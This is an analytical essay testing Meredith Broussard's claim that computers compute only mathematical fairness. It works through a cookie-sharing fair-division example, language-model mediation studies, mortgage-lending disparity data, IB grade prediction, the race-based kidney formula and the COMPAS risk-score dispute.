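# Meredith Broussard on mathematical fairness and social fairness in algorithms

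## The cookie example and the argument built on it

Meredith Broussard is a data journalist, an associate professor at New York University's journalism institute and research director of the NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology. As Broussard (2025) recounts in *Investigating AI*, her doctoral thesis, she worked on AI in the telecom industry in the 1990s, then left technology for journalism. Her book *More than a Glitch* (MIT Press, 2023) is about racial, gender and disability bias in software. She uses "glitch" to mean a temporary fault that a programmer can easily fix. She argues that these biases are structural because they come from the data and from the assumptions of the people who build the systems, so a quick update can't remove them. Her cases include mortgage lending, school grades, kidney tests and policing. In the introduction, she distinguishes mathematical fairness from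 social fairness. Mathematical fairness is the kind a machine can compute, such as giving each of two people 50 percent. Social fairness is an arrangement that the people concerned accept as fair, even if the shares are unequal.

Many of the systems in the book use machine learning. To build one, engineers collect records of past cases. For each old loan, a bank might have the borrower's income, debts and years in the job, and whether the borrower repaid. A program then searches for a formula that links those details to the outcome. It starts with a set of weights, compares the formula's answers with what happened, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The finished formula, called the model, estimates whether a new applicant will repay, based on how people with similar records behaved. The procedure doesn't require an explanation of why a pattern exists, and nothing in it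 separates patterns that reflect prudence from patterns that reflect old discrimination. Broussard explains the process in much the same way in a passage quoted by Lütz (2024) in a review also titled *More than a Glitch*. She says the model predicts on the basis of "what already exists". Asked for an overview of AI in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer* (Vo, 2023), she answered that it is "just math".

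### Two children, one cookie

In *Splitting the Cookie*, an essay adapted from the book, Broussard recalls that her mother kept homemade cookies in a jar with a lid that clanked. Whenever Broussard or her younger brother opened it, the other heard and came for a cookie too. This worked well until only one cookie remained. Then they fought over it, often in tears.

In an arithmetic workbook, the obvious answer is that each child gets 50 percent of the cookie. Broussard writes that a computer would solve the problem the same way, and she grants that this answer is mathematically fair. But a real cookie breaks into a big half and a little half, and the children argue again over who gets which. When she felt peaceable, she offered her brother a deal in which she got the big half and he chose the television show they watched after dinner. He thought for a moment and decided that was fair. Both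 were content with unequal pieces, and Broussard uses this as her example of a socially fair decision.

The homely setting is deliberate. Most writing about technology borrows its examples from Star Trek or Star Wars, Broussard notes in her thesis, and she chooses domestic ones as a feminist intervention. The story has a lot to carry, though. Within a few sentences she moves from it to a claim about computers in general. Laid out in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

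1. Everything a computer does is a computation.
2. So the only fairness a computer can calculate is mathematical fairness.
3. Social fairness follows a different logic, since people can settle on unequal shares and both regard the result as fair.
4. So nobody can use a computer to solve every social problem, and trouble follows when institutions use computers to judge or mediate social decisions.

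Broussard's conclusion that computers cannot solve *every* social problem is more modest than it first sounds. Hardly anyone believes they can, and a bank that scores loans by machine could agree with her without changing its practice. Her claim that "Computers can only calculate mathematical fairness" is stronger, because it would rule out using computers to settle any dispute in which the parties' acceptance matters.

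The 50 percent answer has two separate problems. Cookies break unevenly, though a careful parent could nearly fix that with a knife and a scale. The children also care about the television show, which the workbook leaves out. Only this second problem bears on what computers can and cannot do.

Broussard has made this point more strongly in some places than in others. In the essay, she calls mathematical truth and social truth "fundamentally different systems of logic". In the getAbstract interview *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, she says that the two kinds of fairness are "not always the same thing", which leaves room for overlap. In MIT Technology Review's interview *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI*, she says only that computers are "not very good" at solving social issues. Her version on the podcast Radical AI is much easier to defend. She repeated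 there that computers calculate only mathematical fairness, then added that they are not the best tool for social problems "alone" but can be a really good tool for people to use.

### Technochauvinism

In Broussard's view, people keep handing social decisions to computers, which are badly suited to them, because of technochauvinism. She coined the word in her 2018 book *Artificial Unintelligence* for the bias that computational solutions are superior to all others. She argues that the supposed superiority of computers rests on a claim that the people who make and program them are better than other people. By her account, some technochauvinists have a computer or a software package to sell, some hope to gain status, some run the IT department, and some are simply enthusiastic. The bias usually comes with a belief that decisions a machine reaches by mathematics must be neutral.

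She told getAbstract about a school district that could not find enough bus drivers. Instead of raising wages, the district paid for an algorithm to redraw the routes, and children ended up on buses for hours. She argues instead for using the right tool for the task, which is sometimes a computer and sometimes a book in the hands of a child on a parent's lap, with neither being inherently better.

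The word has caught on, and Broussard reports in her thesis that 375 scholarly publications use it. It is plausible as a description of how institutions buy software, but weaker as an argument about fairness. A salesman's motives don't determine whether the product works, and the rule about tools doesn't specify which tool suits which task, so she needs the cookie example to make the argument about fairness.

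Nothing in the bus story suggests that the program calculated badly. It may have found the best routes possible with too few drivers. The district asked about routes when its trouble was pay, much as the workbook problem includes the cookie but not the television. In both cases, a person left something out of the problem before any machine began to compute.

### Putting the trade into numbers

Economists and computer scientists call the study of such problems fair division. They start from the value each person places on each item and ask which ways of sharing satisfy a given condition. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines the two best-known conditions. A division is *proportional* if each of n people receives at least 1/n of the total value, as that person values it. It is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share above their own. Neither condition requires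 the pieces to be equal or the goods to be of the same kind.

In an invented numerical version of Broussard's story, the big half of the cookie is worth 60 points to either child and the little half 40. Choosing the show is worth 10 to the sister and 30 to the brother. If a parent cuts the cookie exactly in two and tosses a coin for the show, the sister gets 50 + 5 = 55 points on average and the brother gets 50 + 15 = 65. Under the trade, the sister gets the big half, worth 60, and the brother gets the little half and the show, worth 40 + 30 = 70. Each child gets 5 points more than the average under the equal split.

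A program can find the trade without knowing anything about siblings. If each child takes one piece of the broken cookie, there are four ways to hand out the pieces and the show:

| Sister gets | Brother gets | Value to sister | Value to brother | Who prefers the other's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big half | Little half and show | 60 | 70 | Nobody |
| Big half and show | Little half | 70 | 40 | Brother |
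| Little half and show | Big half | 50 | 60 | Both |
| Little half | Big half and show | 40 | 90 | Sister |

Only the trade is envy-free. It is also proportional, because everything together is worth 110 points to the sister and 130 to the brother, and each gets more than half of their own total. Neither test compares her points with his, so it does not matter that nobody can say whether a point of pleasure is the same for both.

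If mathematical fairness means equal shares, the claim that computers can calculate only mathematical fairness is false, because a few lines of code can pick the trade over the 50 percent split. If it means any fairness that a machine can compute, the claim is true by definition, but then the trade is mathematically fair too, and the story no longer shows a gap between mathematical and social fairness. Broussard uses the broader meaning when she talks about testing software. She told getAbstract that there are different kinds of mathematical fairness, and in *ChatGPT 5.5* (2026), a Tech Report interview, she put the number of measures at 21.

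Broussard still has a good reply, which is that somebody has to supply the numbers. Children don't come to the bargain with a value of 30 already assigned to television, and the brother in the story seems to work out what the choice of show is worth to him only while he considers the offer. Somebody also has to think of including television in the bargain, which was the sister's main contribution and came before the arithmetic.

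One experiment suggests that such numbers can be unstable. In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), people played the seller in a quarrel with a buyer over a basketball jersey. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the buyer's bad review, the seller's bad review, and apologies. Afterwards, the sellers stated their priorities again. The two sets of answers had only a moderate average correlation, 0.58, even though the sellers earned a bonus for achieving what they had said they wanted most. Carelessness presumably explains some of the change. But if a quarrel changes what people want, a program that fixes their values at the outset is using slightly outdated preferences.

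The other half of the reply is about consent. The brother said that the deal sounded fair, and on Broussard's account his saying so is much of what made it fair. A program can find the allocation but cannot agree to it for him. That seems right, but the same objection applies to any human outsider who imposes a settlement, such as a mother who decrees the same trade. The parties' ability to refuse is what matters, and people can refuse an offer that a computer has worked out.

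Agreement is also weaker evidence of fairness than the story suggests, because Broussard had more power than her much younger brother. A small boy may say yes because his sister is bigger, or because he has learned that refusing leads to tears. Broussard invites readers who retell the story to add that the power dynamics between the siblings are a small-scale version of those in the wider world.

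The mathematics can help Broussard here. Suppose that, in the invented example, choosing the show is worth only 10 points to the brother. The trade now gives him 50 points, and he would rather have his sister's 60. If he accepts anyway, the envy test shows that he got a bad deal despite his consent. The test works only if he reports his true values, perhaps to someone other than his sister. The computation and the consent therefore each catch something the other misses, which fits what Broussard said on Radical AI much better than it fits the sentence in the book.

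### When the computer can talk

A fair division program requires numerical input. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works with words, so it might generate questions for the children about what they care about and introduce the television without a person mentioning it first. It would then do much of what Broussard's reply reserves for people, except give consent.

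Hale and Gratch tested something close to this. In their experiment, 164 people played the seller and a language model played the buyer. Some pairs had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited from the same online platform, and some had an AI mediator. The AI mediator used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, a smaller one to decide when to step in and a larger one to write the messages. The AI mediators were significantly better than the human mediators at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested significantly more trade-offs. The evidence that they helped the parties reach larger joint gains, in disputes where such gains were possible, was only marginally significant.

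The human mediators were novices, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals. More important for Broussard's argument, every mediator could see how the parties had allotted their points, so the model did not have to find out what anyone valued. Still, the model proposed swaps in ordinary language and left the parties free to refuse, which is very nearly what the sister did.

Older models seem to do worse. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that the models they tested did not divide resources as people prefer, and failed to use money to make up for unequal shares. Money plays the same role there as the television show in Broussard's example. Some of the models did much better when they chose from a list of options, which fits Broussard's reply, since the sister came up with the options in her example. But by 2026 the GPT-5 mediators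 were writing their own proposals, so a weakness found in early 2025 is not strong evidence for her reply.

Han and colleagues tested how language models judge a deal, which is a different skill from proposing one. They cast each model as one of four pirates sharing ten items of treasure and told it what each item was worth to it and what it had received. They then asked whether the share was acceptable or, in some versions, whether it would like to swap. They compared the models' answers with those of 150 people who were asked the same questions. The models matched the corresponding person's answer between 55 and 67 percent of the time, and the advanced reasoning models did worse than some of the small ones. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the comparison, matched about 61 percent of the time. Because people disagree on these questions, even a model that always gave the majority's answer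 would score below 100 percent.

The models applied stricter standards than people did and insisted more on envy-free shares. They almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, whereas people sometimes did. Extra training on human answers mostly taught them to copy the most common response. Broussard could fairly say that this looks like falling back on mathematical fairness. But the difference is one of degree, on puzzles that state every value in advance, and it does not show that the generosity of siblings cannot be computed.

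Broussard has kept criticising language models since the book appeared. In 2023 she told Vo that they are "really nifty" but frozen at the date when their training data ends, while social attitudes keep changing. For her thesis she had Google's NotebookLM summarise *Artificial Unintelligence*, in which she describes kindergarteners who count the pockets in their classroom. The summary said they collected pocket money. Broussard attributes the error to next-token prediction. The model chooses a statistically likely next word, and "money" follows "pocket" far more often than "data" does. In April 2026 she told The Tech Report that ChatGPT 5.5 was a software update, and that bias in the world enters the training data and reappears in the answers. She still draws the distinction itself; the show notes for The Tech Humanist Show's *More Than A Glitch* (2026), a podcast from the same month, list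 the difference between technological and social decisions among the topics. But she did not address in either interview whether a chatbot that suggests the television show is still calculating mathematical fairness.

Her account of next-token prediction suggests one possible answer, that the chatbot would only be repeating a compromise that people often reach in its training text. That may be true, but where a proposal comes from does not settle whether two children will find it fair. The pocket-money slip suggests a better worry, that a model more likely to produce common phrases than odd ones may also be more likely to propose the bargain most siblings would like than the one that suits these two.

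### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers admired *More Than a Glitch*. Kirkus Reviews called it "a sharp rebuke of technochauvinism", and Publishers Weekly called it a "scathing polemic". The net.wars reviewer took its main argument to be that unfairness in computer systems is persistent and structural. The American Scientist reviewer (2023) found the chapter on disability the least compelling but thought that Broussard had used many cases and little theory to show that technochauvinism is a real problem.

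Lütz and the *American Scientist* reviewer both quoted the fairness claim, but neither tested it. Lütz wrote that it prepares readers to see how the people who define models and choose datasets encode bias in them. The reviewer used it as a reason to look for bias in existing technology. Both readings follow Broussard's reasoning without addressing a gap in it. The quarrel over the cookie involves no dataset and no disadvantaged group. Also, a model that has learned discrimination from old records may well fail a mathematical test of fairness, and in that case the problem is not that the computer was limited to mathematics.

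In *Can a machine be racist?*, Barbour praises the book's politics but questions its view of technology, which he finds "rather humanist and instrumental". He points out that scholars of science and technology have long held that technologies also make and use people. This bears on the rule about the right tool, which works best if people know what they want before they choose one.

Brian Clegg made the sharpest criticism in his popsciencebooks review of *More than a Glitch*. He agreed that nobody should use the crime prediction systems Broussard describes, but he found several of her factual statements unsupported and saw a central conflict in the book. Broussard argues early on that repairing bias in an AI system is not enough, because the system doesn't understand circumstances and will always need human input. Later she recommends audits, in which someone examines an algorithm for bias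 and then revises it. After interviewing her, the hosts of Radical AI remarked on a similar tension between her wish that people would not build some of these systems and her interest in improving them. The conflict is less serious if her argument is that computers are good tools in human hands, since it then makes sense to test and repair them. It is more serious if her argument is that computers can calculate only mathematical fairness and that social fairness is entirely different, since a system could then pass every calculation in an audit and still be socially unfair.

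## Lending, school grades and kidney tests

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast episode *Bias in Tech with Meredith Broussard*, the interviewer asked Broussard to pick one case from the book, and she chose mortgage lending. She said the newsroom The Markup had examined mortgage-approval algorithms and found them 40 to 80 percent more likely to deny borrowers of colour than white borrowers. In some metropolitan areas, she said, the disparity was more than 250 percent. She attributed it to redlining, American lenders' long practice of avoiding Black neighbourhoods. As a result, she explained, the records of who got mortgages include few people of colour, and a model built on those records continues the pattern.

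The Markup's investigation is careful work, but it shows something a little different from this.

### What The Markup measured

The Markup's *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) reported the results, and Martinez's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) explained the method. Martinez began with the more than 17 million applications that lenders had reported to the government for 2019. He kept about 2.4 million in which someone applied for a loan without government insurance to buy a home to live in, and the lender either made the loan or refused it. He then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of a denial while the other factors stay fixed. The model had 17 variables, including race, income, property value, debts as a share of income, and the loan as a share of the property's value.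 Lenders had long said that the last two, together with credit scores, would explain the racial gap. Data on the two ratios had recently become public, and the gap remained when the model included them.

The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If a white applicant has a 10 percent chance of denial, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.8, the figure for Black applicants, gives odds of 1 to 5, or a 16.7 percent chance. So "80 percent more likely" describes the increase in the odds, while the chance of denial rises by about two thirds.

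| Applicants | Odds of denial compared with similar white applicants | Chance of denial if a similar white applicant's is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 times | 16.7 percent |
| Native American | 1.7 times | 15.9 percent |
| Asian/Pacific Islander | 1.5 times | 14.3 percent |
| Latino | 1.4 times | 13.5 percent |

Broussard's figure of more than 250 percent is harder to trace. The highest figure Martinez gives for any metropolitan area is 230 percent. The Markup's follow-up article, *Legislators, Regulators Call for Additional Scrutiny of Mortgage-Lending Industry* (2021), puts the disparity in Richmond, Virginia, at more than two and a half times. That would normally mean 150 percent more, but it is easy to misread as 250 percent more.

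The Mortgage Bankers Association raised larger objections in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending*. It said the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories, and excluded government-insured loans, which exist partly for people with low scores and small down payments. The Markup replied that the government strips credit scores from the public data, in part because the industry lobbied for it. It added that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can see the scores, had found lenders 50 to 120 percent more likely to deny Black applicants than white applicants with the same score. That finding shows that credit scores alone don't explain the gap, but not how much of it would remain after accounting for scores, debts and all other factors together.

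Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies founded by the federal government, buy about half of American mortgages, and lenders run applications through the companies' underwriting software. The lender makes the final decision and can depart from the software's recommendation. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, acknowledged in *Investigating Racial Bias in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* (2021) that her reporters could see only the lenders' decisions. The disparity they found could therefore come from the software, the people who overrode it, or both, though Broussard attributes all of it to the algorithms.

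### The same question with credit scores

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential records for 2018 and 2019 that include credit scores and the software's recommendations, which The Markup did not have. Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After the economists accounted for scores, debts, loan size and the recommendation, the unexplained gap was about 2 percentage points for Black applicants and 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. Two points is about a quarter of the white denial rate, which was somewhat under 9 percent. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) kept the estimate of 1 to 2 points.

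Even that may overstate unequal treatment by lenders. The unexplained gap was larger at lenders that were also strict with white applicants, and close to zero at the least strict lenders. The economists take this as a sign that part of the gap reflects risk factors missing from their data, such as an applicant's savings.

I think this makes mortgages a better example of Broussard's distinction, though it seems to count against her. A lender can apply a rule consistently and still pass on the effects of unequal treatment elsewhere or in the past. The Markup described applicants who looked alike on paper but got different answers, which is unfair by almost any mathematical standard. In the economists' account, lenders mostly treat similar files alike, but the files differ. Black applicants' credit scores were on average more than 40 points lower. The software may not use race or neighbourhood,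 yet it recommends approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants. Bhutta and colleagues say these differences in risk stem at least partly from discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, or from the lasting effects of past unequal treatment.

Her account of the mechanism needs correcting, though. She describes a model that learns to imitate past approvals, but a credit score estimates whether someone will repay, and past inequality affects that estimate through the data behind it. According to The Markup, the score that Fannie and Freddie required in 2021, Classic FICO, was based on data from the 1990s and did not reward paying rent on time, though it could fall if unpaid rent went to a debt collector. Payday lenders, which cluster in neighbourhoods where most residents are people of colour, report only missed payments. Underwriting software also considers savings, and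 the typical white family has eight times the wealth of the typical Black family.

### Whether human lenders are fairer

In her essay *How to Investigate an Algorithm*, Broussard (2023) cites a University of California, Berkeley, study that found that Black and Latinx borrowers pay more for mortgages. She puts the extra cost at $765 million a year and warns that if "algorithmic lenders" continue the pattern, the racial wealth gap could become insurmountable.

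The published study is less alarming about algorithms. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared borrowers who posed equivalent risk and estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year. They also compared FinTech lenders, which rely on online applications and automated decisions, with other lenders. On loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stand behind, the racial gap in interest rates was similar at both kinds of lender. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, it was smaller at FinTech lenders for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence of a similar difference in denials. These findings give borrowers little reason to expect a better deal from a loan officer than from an algorithm, though they don't show that the algorithms are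 fair.

Individual cases can go the other way. The Markup reported on Crystal Marie and Eskias McDaniels, a Black couple in Charlotte with credit scores of 805 and 725. Two days before they were due to sign for a house, their loan officer said he had submitted their application perhaps 15 times and been refused each time. The stated reason was that Crystal Marie worked as a contractor, although her white colleagues were also contractors and had mortgages. Her employer sent emails on her behalf and the couple pushed back. The lender, which denied that race had played a part, approved the loan the night before closing. This is close to what Broussard means by a social process, because people raised facts that the first decision had missed. Such a process also favours applicants with a helpful boss and the confidence to argue.

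On the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast, Broussard said it would be mathematically possible to "put a thumb on the scale" in lending software to make approvals more inclusive, but that to the best of her knowledge nobody was doing so. Fannie Mae had announced in August 2021 that its software would start counting on-time rent, and The Markup later reported that Freddie Mac would do the same. Counting rent improves the evidence without favouring any group, so it may not be the kind of change she meant. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a more direct intervention. Language models acting as underwriters showed racial gaps, and instructing them to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

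### A failing grade in Spanish

The pandemic kept the International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school diploma programme, from holding its exams in 2020. As the American Scientist reviewer recounts from Broussard's book, the IB used the available data on students and their schools to build a model that predicted the grade each student would have earned. Isabel Castañeda, who is fluent in Spanish and English, hoped to earn credit with a high score in Spanish, but the model gave her a failing grade. The reviewer blames this on her school's very low success rates on IB exams.

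An invented formula shows how this can happen. IB grades run from 1 to 7. Suppose the predicted grade is 60 percent the student's own coursework and 40 percent the school's past average. A student whose work deserves a 7 gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4 at a school that averages 3, and 6.6 at a school that averages 6. Giving the school's average more weight would lower the first student's grade further.

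Such a formula can do well on the usual statistical measures. Students at schools with poor past results tend to get poor results themselves, so using the school's record may reduce the average error, and the overall spread of grades can be much the same as in a normal year. But the formula harms strong students at weak schools, who may have to retake tests and college classes or lose a place they had hoped for.

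Arithmetic in general is not to blame. An ordinary exam also gives a student a number by adding up marks, and most students accept that, at least in principle. Those marks come from answers the student wrote, whereas the 2020 grade came partly from the results of earlier students at the same school, which a student's own fluency could not change.

### The kidney multiplier

The third case does not involve machine learning. Kidney doctors rely on the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A higher estimate, or eGFR, means healthier kidneys. Until 2021, the standard American formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients. One widely used version, from 2009, multiplied it by 1.159.

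The multiplier mattered most near a cut-off. American patients can begin to collect waiting time for a transplant when their eGFR falls to 20. Two patients of the same age and sex with identical blood tests might both have an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient would qualify, but the multiplier would raise the Black patient's result to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so that patient would have to get sicker before qualifying.

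In a 2022 interview with The Markup, *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence*, Broussard attributes the multiplier to the incorrect assumption that Black people have greater muscle mass, which she traces to slavery. She warns that any AI system built on the formula would repeat the error.

The formula's history is slightly more complicated, but it supports Broussard's argument. The researchers who built the formula had found that Black participants in their data had, on average, higher measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine. The multiplier made the formula fit those averages, whatever the true reason for the difference. It had a statistical basis, but it was still a poor way to treat a person. It applied in full even to a Black patient with little muscle, and it allowed only two categories, Black and not Black. Broussard says in the same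 interview that she is a Black woman with a white parent and used to get upset at forms with no box for her. Under the old formula, her choice of box could have changed her kidney result by 16 percent.

In 2021 a new formula that doesn't use race replaced the old one. Broussard said on the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast that millions of people now have access to life-saving treatment because of the change. That can't be right for transplants, since the American kidney waiting list holds only around 90,000 people and a new formula doesn't supply more kidneys. The new formula changes who qualifies and when. Switching formulas did not by itself restore the time patients had already lost. In 2023 the network that runs the list told hospitals to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and credit them with the missing time.

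### Three different faults

Broussard uses all of these cases to argue that the trouble with computers is more than a glitch, but different things went wrong in them.

One fault is biased historical data. A record can be accurate and still carry the effects of past discrimination, as savings and credit histories do in lending. More precise arithmetic won't remove those effects, because they come from the data rather than the calculation. Broussard's distinction matters here because a bank can apply one rule to everybody and people can still reasonably object to the result.

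Another problem is the use of bad proxies, which stand in for things nobody has measured. Kidney tests used race as a proxy for muscle mass, the grading algorithm used a school's past results as a proxy for a student's Spanish, and lenders use credit histories that leave out rent as a proxy for reliability. These cases support the distinction between mathematical and social fairness less than Broussard suggests, because better evidence would often improve the calculation by its own standards. For example, a conversation with Castañeda would have shown that she speaks Spanish.

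The remaining problem is that no formula can supply the goal. David Sanchez, a former housing-finance policy analyst, told The Markup that lenders should look for less discriminatory alternatives even to factors that validly predict risk. A programmer can build in that search and estimate how many extra defaults each alternative would bring, but somebody has to decide how many defaults to accept and who should pay for them. The IB faced a similar choice. Even a very accurate prediction would have taken away a student's chance to do better than anyone expected, and the model could not determine whether that loss was acceptable in a pandemic.

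The kidney formula involved both a bad proxy and a question about goals. Its repair was mathematical, which counts against the idea that computation and social fairness are separate. But the old formula could have kept fitting its averages indefinitely. People had to decide that a better fit did not justify making Black patients wait longer, and that judgement led to the new formula.

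## Risk scores and the COMPAS dispute

The fourth chapter of *More than a Glitch*, "Machine Fairness and the Justice System", deals with software that predicts crime. Although Broussard welcomed a corrected formula in medicine, Broussard (2023) argues in this chapter that the United States should "fix the human system" before it adds any digital system to policing. She thinks reform is necessary but that it "will not be found in machines".

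### Watchlists in Chicago and Pasco County

Broussard discusses the case of Robert McDaniel, a Chicago resident whom predictive policing software identified as likely to be involved in a shooting, without indicating whether he would be the shooter or the victim. Police officers visited him, brought in social workers and watched him closely. According to the American Scientist reviewer, people began to think he was an informant, and attackers shot him on two occasions. McDaniel had told the police that their attention put him in danger, but they took the shootings as a sign that the software worked.

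The software's prediction was correct by the usual test of accuracy, which compares a prediction with what happened later. That test assumes that the prediction didn't change the outcome. Here the police response to the prediction seems to have caused the shootings, so a department could make such software look more accurate by endangering more people.

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office listed people it considered likely to break the law, using arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and what Broussard calls arbitrary decisions by analysts. Deputies then monitored and harassed the people on the list, often without a warrant or evidence of a crime. This affected almost 1,000 people over five years. The office also kept a separate list of schoolchildren it thought might become criminals, using their grades, attendance and child welfare histories, and didn't tell their parents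 or teachers. After the Tampa Bay Times exposed the programme, the office's analysts lost access to student grades.

Pasco is weak evidence about the limits of computation, because the analysts used their own judgement and even a flawless forecast would not have entitled deputies to harass anyone. It is better evidence for Broussard's view that people need fixing first, since a police force that behaves this way will do harm with any list. But her rule is difficult to apply in a courtroom, because judges decide every day who will wait for trial in jail and can't pause until the human system is in order. She is more accommodating in another passage from the same chapter, where she asks for human checks on computational decisions and also for "computational checks on human decisions". LLRX reproduces that passage in its review of the book, *Artificial Intelligence and Unconscious Bias Risk*.

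Broussard writes that lawyers and computer scientists periodically raise the idea of using machines instead of judges. American courts have moved partly in that direction by using risk scores to advise judges. The best-known dispute over such scores began in 2016, seven years before her book, and concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now Equivant).

### What ProPublica counted

COMPAS gives a defendant scores from 1 to 10, based on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends use illegal drugs, among other things, but not race. The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, adopted the scores in 2008 to help relieve jail crowding by identifying people whom judges could safely release before trial.

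*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, opens with two people from Broward. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, was rated high risk after she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and dropped it when a woman came running after them. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, was rated low risk after shoplifting $86.35 worth of tools, though he had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. A tool that is wrong about four times in ten will produce many such pairs, so one pair can't establish a racial pattern.

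ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people, kept those from the pretrial stage, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. For their main comparison, they used 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up. They counted any score of 5 or more as a high-risk label and any new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters.

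| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, labelled high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled high risk | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
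| Share of high-risk labels that were right | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique. Its main defence was that a high-risk label was correct at about the same rate for each race, a condition called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica pointed to calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group.

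ProPublica and Northpointe divided the same number by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 Black defendants wrongly labeled high-risk by the 1,795 who did not reoffend, which gives 45 percent. Northpointe's measure divides them by the 2,174 who received the label, which gives 37 percent, compared with 41 percent for white defendants. A judge has reason to care about Northpointe's measure, because it indicates how far to trust the label, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's. ProPublica drew a similar contrast in its reply, between the product's customers, mainly judges, and the defendants it wrongly classified.

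Some of Northpointe's other objections were weaker, such as its complaint that ProPublica had lumped medium scores together with high ones. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, counting only scores of 8 to 10 made the disparity worse, with Black non-reoffenders three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. But the response wrongly argues that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, because the score shifts the odds more for white defendants. In ProPublica's own table, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants, because Black defendants had a higher overall rate of reoffending.

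ProPublica also made an error in assembling the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the overall reoffending rate should have been 36.2 percent instead of 45.1 percent. The correction changes how often the labels were right but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap that ProPublica reported remains.

### Why both sides could be right

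Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the competing measures in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups. FNR is the false negative rate, so 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk. FPR is the false positive rate.

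The equation follows from counting the people in each category. The reoffenders the tool flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who don't reoffend. Dividing the wrongly flagged share of the group by 1 − p, the share who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose 50 percent of people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 40 percent do in another group of the same size. In both groups, the tool's high-risk label is correct for 60 percent of the people who receive it, and the tool gives that label to 60 percent of those who reoffend.

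| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 240 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 400 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 | 160 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 27 percent would require either missing more of its reoffenders or letting the label's accuracy differ between groups. If the label must stay right 60 percent of the time, the tool can catch only 200 of Group A's reoffenders instead of 300. If it must still catch 300, the label has to be right 69 percent of the time in Group A and 60 percent in Group B, which would give a judge a reason to read the same label differently for each group. Chouldechova calculated that the first approach would miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders in the Broward data, up from 28 percent.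 She thought the second might be preferable in some cases, perhaps with a different cutoff for each group.

Different base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If the other two quantities in the equation had been equal, the Black false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times the white one. It was 1.9 times as high because the tool also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, 72 percent against 52 percent of white reoffenders. Some imbalance was unavoidable under predictive parity, but its size depended partly on where the cutoff was set.

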